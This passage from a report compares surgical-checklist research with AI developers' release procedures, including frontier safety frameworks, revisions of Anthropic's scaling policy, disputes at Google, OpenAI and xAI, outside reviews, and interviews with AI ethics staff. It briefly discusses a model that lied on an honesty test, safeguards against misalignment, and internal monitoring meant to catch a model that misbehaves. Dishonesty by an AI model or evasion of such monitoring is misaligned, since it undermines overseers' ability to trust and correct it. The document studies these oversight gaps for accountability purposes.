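A high completion rate is weak evidence by itself that a checklist works. Ontario's hospitals reported completion rates of at least 98% but had no clear fall in deaths or complications, while the Norwegian hospitals recorded full use in only 73% of operations and had far fewer complications with the checklist than without it. If an AI company announced that staff had completed its release checklist for 99% of launches, outsiders would still know almost nothing about the checklist's effects.

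The Copenhagen study suggests a better audit. An AI developer could take a sample of finished checklists and compare the answers with test logs, meeting records and launch times. It should also check when each step was done, because a safety test on last month's version of a model doesn't cover later work, just as a sponge count that ends too early doesn't cover the rest of the operation.

The Ontario surgeon's remark about nurses also applies to release gates. If a tool stays locked until every box is ticked, an engineer who is late for a launch has a strong reason to tick them all. The records would then look perfect even if the engineer had skipped some checks. The risk is greatest for questions that call for discussion, such as whether an outside reviewer has raised any concerns.

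The size of the surgical benefit does not transfer to AI release checklists. Part of that benefit probably came from giving antibiotics on time, which doctors already knew to be effective, and few items on a release checklist have comparable evidence behind them. The emphasis on speaking aloud transfers only partly, because a surgical team needs to hear about a patient's allergy, while a software test can block a launch without anyone announcing the result.

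AI companies also cannot evaluate their checklists by counting deaths. The Ontario study included more than 200,000 operations and still could not distinguish a modest benefit from none, and no developer releases that many models. But a company could use the stepped-wedge design by introducing a new checklist to its product teams in random order. Someone outside those teams would have to count something more frequent than disasters, such as serious faults that the teams find before launch.

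## What AI developers' written procedures say and how they have been changed

Researchers filmed operations in Copenhagen, but outsiders can rarely watch an AI company decide whether to release a model. Most public evidence about release procedures comes from the companies' own publications, mainly their frontier safety frameworks. The frameworks leave out most of the checks a product team would run for ordinary faults. They are good evidence of which rules a company has announced and when it changed them, but much weaker evidence of what its staff do.

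### Who checks, who approves and what can stop a release

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces the main rules of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for the dangerous capabilities it tracks. It commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Its internal Safety Advisory Group approves the harm scenarios on which the thresholds are based.

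Google DeepMind first identifies how a model could foreseeably cause severe harm, then sets each "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum capability a model would need to cause it. Microsoft rates each capability it tracks as low, medium, high or critical, and uses the rating to inform decisions about safeguards and deployment. Microsoft defines these levels in words rather than scores because methods of assessing the risk are still developing and it wants some flexibility.

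A "high" rating may therefore mean different things at two companies. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google asks how much expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft's high level covers helping someone with a scientific education make a known weapon and helping an expert make a new one. Comparing the companies' ratings raises the same problem as comparing "anxiety" on two wards.

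All twelve policies explain how the company may update them, but only seven commit to tests that draw out a model's full abilities. METR's count records whether a policy contains an element, not how strict it is. METR counts xAI as having thresholds, although xAI's policy outlines thresholds that it "may utilize".

The count is also out of date for Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy. Under the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (3.4, July 2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the models' dangerous capabilities, the company's safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Other staff comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and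 deployment.

The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create.

The officer must approve relevant deployment decisions, so this step can block a release. But Anthropic's policy largely leaves the two executives to decide what would justify a refusal. The reports are also due on a regular schedule rather than with each release, though if Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks.

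Changing the policy involves more people than approving a release. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the officer propose a change, the Board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text with a record of the differences. A product team cannot reword it. Senior management therefore made the changes that appear in these documents, whereas in Tromsø the nurses who used the standard changed it themselves.

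### Checks in the tools and promises in the policy

A policy can promise that no model will be released before its safeguards are ready, even if the release software does not block an early release. Public documents contain little about which promises the companies' software enforces.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several "blocking interventions", including isolated environments for training and testing, automatic classifiers that block some activity inside the company, and reviews of proposed code changes. It also describes a review that takes place before a model is used within the company, and monitoring that examines activity after it has happened, which can detect a problem but cannot prevent the first instance. These controls mostly guard against a model that misbehaves while Anthropic's own staff are using it, and may do little about a product team in a hurry to launch.

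Some older security measures also depend on software. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to require several people to authorise access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to let only approved programs run on staff computers. It said many of its planned measures were already in place, but called the description non-binding.

A numerical limit is the easiest kind of rule to build into a launch tool, and xAI published one in August 2025. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Either no launch tool enforced the limit, or someone had set the tool to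 ignore this model, and in both cases the limit had no effect on the release.

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and campaigns for stricter ones. The group argues that dishonesty matters more in a model that carries out tasks by itself. Even if xAI was right about coding models, it announced the exception only when it needed one.

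### Nine versions of one framework

Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history. The company published the first version in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, reaching version 3.4. It keeps a public log with reasons for most of the changes (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | Main changes | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer interval between tests; a threshold for self-replication became a prompt for more testing; new threshold for AI research | Mixed |
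| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | More detailed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional commitment to pause; new Risk Reports and public goals | Looser on pauses, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; statement that the company remains free to pause | Small |
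| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Further changes to review and redaction | Mixed |

The changes run in different directions, whereas practical drift would predict that they all run in one. Several still resemble drift in that the company adjusted a rule to match what it had found practical. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the extra days had allowed better testing and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. This argument is reasonable, but a three-day delay is weak evidence that the company needed three more months.

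The timing of the 2.2 revision was more suspicious. Before the revision, Anthropic's stricter package of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), did not have to protect against the most sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. The revision extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the change minor, but it took effect in the same month that the company first activated ASL-3, so the standard became easier to meet just as it began to apply.

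Some edits to version 3 changed few words but affect who is in a position to object. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each Risk Report. In version 3.4, it promises comprehensive internal feedback but doesn't require the reviewers to be separate. Version 3.0 also entitled all staff with regular clearance to the unredacted report. Now at least 200 employees receive it, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. In return, Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction it makes in the public version.

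### The end of the unconditional pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The wording was less direct than many later summaries suggest. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outran the company's safety procedures.

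Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows how the rule worked shortly before the rewrite. Staff began with a preliminary assessment. Full testing followed if the model had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, if six months of other improvements had accumulated, or if the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods.

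The testers then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold. If they could not, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it and introduce stronger safeguards. However, if the company was unable to introduce the full safeguards at once, it could use interim measures to reduce the risk.

Version 3.0 replaced this with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other contains what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. It "cannot commit" to following the second list alone. It now promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

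- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risks under control, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

The policy requires no delay in the situation between these two, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If that is right, the first situation will seldom arise. The second requires proof about every competitor, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. The promise remains in the policy, but it will probably rarely take effect.

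Version 3.4 defines the threshold for AI research as a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In its worked example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result would be an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet the definition.

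In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, stated that this model had not met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. But someone who read only the system card would not have learned of the wider decision.

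Crossing the threshold now commits Anthropic to an outside review whenever its Risk Report contains significant redactions. The company also plans to respond with measures such as comprehensive logs of AI development and ambitious security projects. Version 2.2 had a similar but not identical threshold, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development. The company required at least the next level of security for such a model, strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights. The rewrite therefore removed a firm requirement that might otherwise have applied within the year.

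### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

Anthropic paused training after dropping its duty to do so. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January because it had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

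A safety concern changed the schedule of an expensive project, which is better evidence that such concerns have practical consequences than any sentence in the policy. Anthropic also acted more strictly than its published rule required, which does not fit well with decoupling.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm how much the delay slowed the company's work, however. Two commenters on StanislavKrym's post discussed this without any inside evidence. One asked whether the company might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. The other replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

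Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The rule applies where the pressure is greatest, because staff who want to build the next model quickly have the strongest reason to start using the current one at once. It restricts work inside the company, which most release checks do not cover.

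A waiting period is much easier to audit than a capability threshold. An inspector needs only the dates when the model became available and when researchers began to use it. People could still argue about when a model counts as new and which work counts as improving future models. The wait also helps only if staff spend the 14 days looking for problems and somebody can extend it if they find any.

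In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, management can end them without revising the policy or recording a change in the log. Amodei also proposes legislation that would include outside audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself, which suggests that he does not regard voluntary restraint as enough.

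### Whether open revision is hollowing out

Anthropic (2026) defended the February rewrite by explaining what had and had not worked under the old policy. That policy had led the company to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and to put the ASL-3 safeguards into force in May 2025. It had also encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. But its thresholds were ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because newer models had appeared by the time it ended.

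Anthropic added that it could have kept the old promises and defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. That would have been hollowing out in the sense used here, because the promises would have stayed in writing without affecting any decision. An open retreat has the advantage that everyone can see it and object.

The old rule may also have distorted the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the rule, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", Gallagher reports. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. The surgeon in Ontario described much the same incentive among nurses filling in the surgical checklist.

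Critics see a simpler explanation. Gallagher points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate safety rules that reduced returns. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

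Ambiguous tests and pressure from competitors are different kinds of reason for changing the procedure, and only the ambiguity tells us whether the procedure worked. If tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, a better test or a clearer threshold is an appropriate response. Competition gives a company more to lose by pausing, but it does not make the model any safer. Anthropic replies that if one careful company paused, the most careless ones could end up in the lead, which would increase the total risk. That might be true, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023, when the company made the promise.

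The rewrite is best described as an open weakening of one rule, with some real gains in disclosure. It was not hollowing out, because the new text clearly differs from the old commitment, and it was not the kind of local adaptation that nurses practised. The closest parallel in Tromsø is the managers' decision to make NANDA terms optional, after which the use of official terms fell but the care plans continued. Whether Anthropic's new reports continue to matter depends on whether they change any decisions.

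The company's public goals provide a little evidence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of each goal after the company completes it or changes it substantially. One goal was to build an internal method that found ways round the company's filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward scheme for outside testers. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. It judged its own success, but it had to compare its results with those of outsiders, which is more demanding than marking a checklist item as done.

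Gallagher is also concerned about which of Anthropic's promises are binding. Shortly before a Californian law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with it, while its detailed policy remained voluntary. An auditor who checked only the legal document would probably find full compliance, because Anthropic promised so little in it.

### Deep Think and disputes over meaning

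A company can change what a rule requires without editing it. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

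The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model, so that model's evaluations applied. When asked a further question, Google said it had also run more safety tests, which showed that the update was safe to release. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, and that people had therefore used an unannounced model for seven days while Google referred to tests of its predecessor.

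The jump in the score is large enough to make Google's first answer unconvincing. The promise concerns gains in performance, which a new mode can bring even if the underlying model is the same. But the two scores exaggerate the effect of the update, because the lower one belongs to the ordinary model, not the previous version of Deep Think. A high score on reasoning puzzles also does not establish that a model has become more dangerous.

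If Google did run further tests before the launch, as its second answer indicates, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update and only failed to publish the result. The inference about the newer model rests mainly on the timing of the two releases. Internal test logs with dates and model versions would settle both questions. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Google skipped a check or ran it and did not publish the result.

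OpenAI faced a similar dispute in the same month. It classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. Critics argued that this classification should have triggered the framework's safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear.

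In the Google, OpenAI and xAI cases, the company read its rule narrowly when a broad reading would have required more work or delayed a release. None of them needed to change the text to do this, so even a complete log of revisions would not record this kind of adaptation. The cases come from one watchdog's list of complaints, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies chose the broad reading, which nobody would have complained about.

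The disputes also show that a precise rule is not always better protected than a vague one. xAI had a clear number but still argued about its scope, while OpenAI argued about the meaning of its broader language. None of the three developers had an independent person with the authority to decide the question before the launch.

### What outside reviewers can and cannot see

The twelve companies' frameworks can be compared with one another, but few people have been able to check whether the companies follow them. Gallagher notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, described the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain and outside assessments of compliance as still limited.

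METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show how much a reviewer's ability to verify claims depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its reasoning was coherent, but could not establish from the report alone whether the monitoring had taken place as described. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but removed nothing.

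METR had much more information, including extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They disagreed about whether the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, a judgement that triggers duties under the policy, and METR thought it plausible that they had.

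Readers of the published assessment cannot fully repeat that judgement. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to withhold details that could help other developers advance faster. This may well be a sound reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list what it could not discuss. But the public still has to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations.

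Even an unredacted policy would omit the facts that matter most for a release checklist: how many launches the responsible officer had refused, what share of tests finished after the launch date was set, and how many times an executive had accepted a risk so that a release could proceed.

Anthropic promises to commission an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. Version 3.0 limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that staff had drafted each report, collected comments and sent it to the right executives, without checking whether the report had changed any decisions.

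## Interviews and surveys with people who build AI systems

A company's own staff are better placed than outside reviewers to know whether a safety check changed a decision. Since 2020, researchers have interviewed or surveyed more than 600 people who build AI systems or try to make them fairer and safer. Most of the studies do not name the companies and ask about fairness or ethics in ordinary products, so few participants can be identified as working on frontier models.

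None of these researchers watched a team take a model through release. They relied on what engineers told them, and an engineer's memory of a review may be no more accurate than the ticks on the Copenhagen surgical checklist.

### A checklist written with its users

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) starts from the failures of checklists in other fields. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote pre-flight checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own operations. Pilots skipped or merged items that seemed to repeat other checks, and so missed critical actions. The researchers therefore wanted to involve the users of an AI checklist before it was finished.

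Researchers worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, including product managers, engineers and designers. In interviews, the researchers asked how teams dealt with unfair results, such as a system working worse for one group of users than for another. In workshops, participants commented on a draft checklist item by item and discussed how their teams might use it.

Most teams had no formal process for raising problems. An engineer might notice one by chance and mention it to a colleague sitting nearby. One participant felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" for speaking up, and others worried that doing so would hurt their careers. They hoped a checklist would make raising concerns part of the job, so that nobody would be seen as a troublemaker for stopping a launch.

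They also expected colleagues to do the minimum. One warned that any item with a numerical target would be easy to game, so the finished checklist has no pass marks. Teams are meant to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms and define their own criteria for fairness at six stages, from the first idea to monitoring after launch.

Without a number, teams have less to game, but it is also harder to say that a team has failed. Under the checklist, a team that can't remove a harm found in testing should document why and consider abandoning development. The team that wants to launch may therefore also decide whether to stop. The checklist could have little effect even if nobody changed its wording.

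### Adapting the checklist

Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations, mostly large technology companies, to adapt the same checklist to their own work while thinking aloud. Only three had used it before, so the others mainly described what they would do.

Much of the adaptation resembled the nurses' additions in Tromsø. A participant who worked on health care said that a general checklist needed extra items, such as one on protecting patients' information. Others wanted to regroup the items or skip stages that did not apply. Another participant loved the question about whom a system would give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to ask what they were supposed to do about it. A nurse could make a broad diagnosis useful by adding a note about the patient, but to act on this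 question an AI team would have to invent a task, find someone to do it and decide when it was finished.

Adapting the list had benefits of its own. One team discussed its ethics checklist at the start of each project. When somebody later asked why a model included race or gender, the team could point to an earlier conversation about needing that information to measure whether the model affected groups differently. One participant thought the main result of a checklist was the awareness people gained from working on it, not the finished form. These accounts support the co-construction view, although nobody measured whether the resulting systems were fairer.

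The greater difficulty was ownership. Participants expected product managers to adapt the checklist, since they already handled other compliance work, but one said the template had no clear owner and stopped developing as a result. Another did not know who had the authority to say "go" or "no-go" once the team had completed an item, and wanted a trained adviser to approve the work. A third feared that handing the checklist to a compliance officer would turn it into "busywork". The last two could both be right, since teams may think harder about questions they have chosen themselves but still need somebody outside the team who can refuse a launch.

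Adaptation can also cause problems when a team reuses the adapted form for a different purpose. Madaio and colleagues retell a case in which a team altered a form for documenting one dataset, then reused it for a second dataset that it thought was similar. The form lacked sections that were highly relevant to the second dataset. The original change may have been sensible, so to catch this a reviewer would have had to compare the altered form with the new data as well as with the original form.

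### Reviews that come after the decision

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people about what prevented companies from putting AI ethics into practice. Most were current or former ethics staff at companies with between about 6,000 and hundreds of thousands of employees. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The sample may therefore be missing people with the most serious complaints or the most sensitive successes.

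Few product teams were hostile to ethics staff, but they were short of time because senior managers had set launch dates. They often asked for a review only after training the model, when a serious objection meant rushed changes or a delay. Participants had better experiences when they joined during the design, while the team could still change direction easily.

One interviewee, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because each product team had its own standards and the company reviewed launches. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem close to a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. The local standards may have been good in other respects, but a central fairness check could have had little effect on launches that never reached it.

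Ahlawat and colleagues give more detail about release reviews. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies selling mainly to businesses. The researchers asked how these staff turned experiments into standard procedures, and whether the procedures then changed products.

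One applied scientist joined a high-priority launch three months before the product was due to ship and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company did have well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. On another project, for a generative AI product, the same scientist's team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team kept the feature it hoped to sell but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. The review therefore had some effect, but the product team decided which limits to accept.

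Lack of access could weaken a review. Some product teams did not let ethics staff test a product through the interface its users would have, so one ethics team had to write its own software to collect the product's answers. A manager said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. The review could still take place, but staff might test the wrong thing or finish too late.

Several interviewees said staff had known before release about faults in generative AI products that later made the news. This suggests that the checks had found real problems and the companies had gone ahead anyway. But some ethics staff defended such decisions because they thought it was impossible to fix everything in advance and reasonable to release a product labelled as experimental. A launch with known faults therefore doesn't prove that the review lacked substance, since someone may have weighed the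 faults and accepted them.

Many participants knew what they had measured and recommended, but could not say how the product teams had then made their final decisions. Their accounts are therefore good evidence about who had authority, but much weaker evidence about how often a review changed a product.

### Persuasion in place of authority

Ethics staff with little formal power relied on personal influence. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues found out which member of each team the others listened to, and made sure that person attended the presentation of results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. This second approach persuaded engineers who might have ignored a moral argument, but it works less well when the safer product is also slower, more expensive or less popular.

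Personal influence is also easy to lose. Companies often reorganised their teams, and one intern had three bosses in three months. A new manager might not know about an earlier promise to fix something, and the person who secured that promise might have moved. The check could then lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. Much the same happened with the care plans at Akershus, where nurses who arrived after the ward moved received no training in them.

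Objecting to a launch could have serious personal consequences. One participant had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he would have had to tell teams to cancel launches, with no protection if they took it badly. Others said that colleagues from marginalised groups felt more of this pressure. Staff without such protection have a reason to write a mild review even when no manager asks for one.

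These interviewees had a professional interest in stronger ethics teams, and nearly all of them had the same perspective on the problem. Product managers might have described some of the same disputes as reasonable compromises. But people at different companies reported late reviews and weak authority in separate studies, and the director's account is consistent with these reports.

### Scores and pass marks

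Building a test into a company's software makes it easy to repeat. Some of the teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study added measures of fairness or toxic language to the system engineers used to compare two versions of a product, so engineers saw these scores next to the business results without asking for them. One participant said it was harder to get anybody to act on a score than to add the score. In the terms used earlier, the companies had automated the test but had not attached it to a release gate.

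Ali and colleagues describe the resulting problem as a form of decoupling in which staff carry out a procedure that has little connection with the outcome it is supposed to produce. This differs from ignoring a policy. An auditor who checked the test logs would find real tests and scores, and could still miss that nothing depended on them.

Engineers often wanted a pass mark. When one ethics specialist recommended a fairness test, the engineers asked whether the model needed to reach 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer or legal standard. The practitioners who helped to write the 2020 checklist had objected to such numbers because teams would aim for them. A company therefore has to choose between a vague item, where few people know what counts as failing, and a precise one, which people may satisfy without solving the problem.

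Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, came closer to observing this behaviour. They studied 30 practitioners from research and industry, in fields such as health care and finance. Each examined whether a model could predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and explained their reasoning aloud. Twenty already knew a fairness toolkit, a collection of code that calculates measures of fairness and can adjust a model to improve them. The other ten did the first task without a toolkit, then received a tutorial and worked on a second health-care problem.

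The toolkits prompted the ten newcomers to consider whether the model's predictions would be fair, which they had not naturally done before the tutorial. Afterwards, they discussed unfair results, possible remedies and the resulting loss of accuracy. However, six of the newcomers, four of the nine participants with more experience and two of the 11 with the most experience trusted the toolkit too much. They calculated every available measure without asking whether it suited the problem, or called a model satisfactory because it had reached certain values, often on measures they had picked arbitrarily.

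The groups are small, and people may behave differently with a researcher listening than in a real project with a deadline. Still, Herdman and colleagues warn nurses against a similar mistake, choosing a diagnosis from a screen without connecting it to the patient. In both cases the tool supplies an official answer that looks finished.

Conversation seemed to protect against this. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines chose their measures to suit the problem. Some newcomers said they had learned more from the interviewer's questions than from the toolkit. An AI company could therefore ask each team to report why it chose a test as well as the score, though written explanations can also become routine.

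### Teams that build on other people's models

Many developers now start with a model that another organisation has trained. A checklist that begins with choosing the training data does not suit them, because they cannot change that choice and may not know what the data were. Madaio and colleagues point out that someone then has to decide which items are irrelevant, which are impossible and which belong to another team. Even if each decision is sensible, an item may be left undone because everyone thinks someone else has completed it.

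Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, used 18 interviews and a survey of 86 people to study downstream developers' safety concerns, precautions and obstacles at each stage of a project. The developers were generally aware of safety concerns but often took inadequate precautions when preparing a project and choosing a model. Their practices also varied widely. The researchers mainly blamed a lack of concrete guidance, along with poor documentation and gaps in knowledge.

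Most of these developers never had a standard, so they can hardly have stripped one of its substance by adapting it. They are more like the Australian nurses who had never used a standard terminology. The results may not apply to large AI companies, since several interviewees worked at small firms or on open-source projects. Recruitment was also difficult. The researchers contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and interviewed only 13 of them. The other five interviewees came from the researchers' own professional network.

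Later tests may not be able to correct an early choice of model. If a team selects a model without checking how its maker tested it, the team may discover a serious weakness only after building a product around it. A release checklist would then catch the fault when it is most expensive to fix and when the launch date creates the same pressure that ethics staff described.

Knowledge of AI ethics also varies between roles within a company. For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They asked about familiarity with principles such as fairness and transparency, knowledge of regulations, and methods of reducing risk. Product managers and the analysts who specify what a system must do were generally more familiar with the principles than software testers. Security and privacy staff knew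 more about data protection but less about most other principles.

Managers may therefore write checklist items that testers understand differently. The tests could still be good, because testers also reported looking for faults that affected vulnerable users, which a person can do well without knowing the official name of a principle. The survey measured what people said they knew and did. It also included some people who used AI at work but did not develop it, so its averages are weak evidence about any one release team.

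Participants from government and medium-sized companies described stronger ethical procedures than those from smaller or less structured organisations did. In *Harmful Impacts of ML*, Balayn (2025) likewise found no common standard in how developers understood and handled harms. Given this initial variation, a difference between two teams' practices is not enough to show that either team drifted from a shared procedure.

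### How some checks gained force

The best example of a checklist that helped staff raise a concern comes from accessibility, which means making products usable by disabled people. A participant in the 2020 study recalled that teams at first refused to delay a launch over accessibility problems, but that they "definitely block shipping" now. The list made the requirements clear, and it no longer mattered whether only one person had asked for the review. This is one person's recollection, and accessibility faults are probably easier to define than unfairness. Still, the check described here became stronger with use, whereas under practical drift we would expect it to weaken.

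Some of the reviews that Ahlawat and colleagues studied developed in the same direction. They were optional at first, and ethics staff had to keep "banging on virtual doors" to find teams willing to take part. This trial period let staff improve the procedure and let product teams get used to it. The reviews then became compulsory, with support from senior managers.

At companies with established reviews, several named people had to approve different stages of a release. They could require essential changes before launch and schedule less urgent ones for later. Participants said senior managers read the documents closely enough to question selective results and ask how a team had chosen its tests. It is harder to fill in a form without thought when people read it this closely, just as the Tromsø plans were more useful because the next shift read them.

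Attaching a new check to an existing one also helped. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023) calls this "piggybacking", for instance when staff add fairness questions to a privacy review that every product must already pass. This gives the new questions an owner and a place in the schedule, but reviewers trained in privacy may treat fairness as a minor part of their own subject.

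Legal requirements gave ethics staff the most leverage. One participant said a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any executive's objection. But the work then narrowed to what the law covered, and some teams had to neglect projects on explaining models or giving users more control. The same leverage could also encourage the symbolic compliance that Edelman described.

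These gains were also fragile. Several participants lost their jobs in layoffs before the study began or after their interviews. A compulsory review could remain in the release procedure after the people who knew how to conduct it had left, and no one could tell from its wording that they were gone.

### The nurses' reasons and the AI staff's reasons

Many of the reasons that AI staff give for skipping or weakening a check have a counterpart in the hospitals.

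| Mechanism | Among nurses | Among AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear ownership | Nobody updated a shared diabetes plan for two years | Nobody clearly owns the template or can say "no-go" |
| Lack of time | Nurses put off updating plans on busy wards | Product teams put off reviews to meet launch dates |
| Poor fit | Standard terms are too broad for psychiatric patients | Items on training data do not suit teams using a ready-made model |
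| Dependence on individuals | Care plans fall out of use after staff changes | Reorganisations break up alliances with product teams |
| Bad timing | The plan is written early and not revised | The review begins when the product is almost finished |

The two cases differ most in timing. The English nurses' plans could guide care at first, but many AI reviews began so late that they were of little use from the start. Reminders to update the form would have helped the nurses, but an AI team needs the review before it commits to a design and a date.

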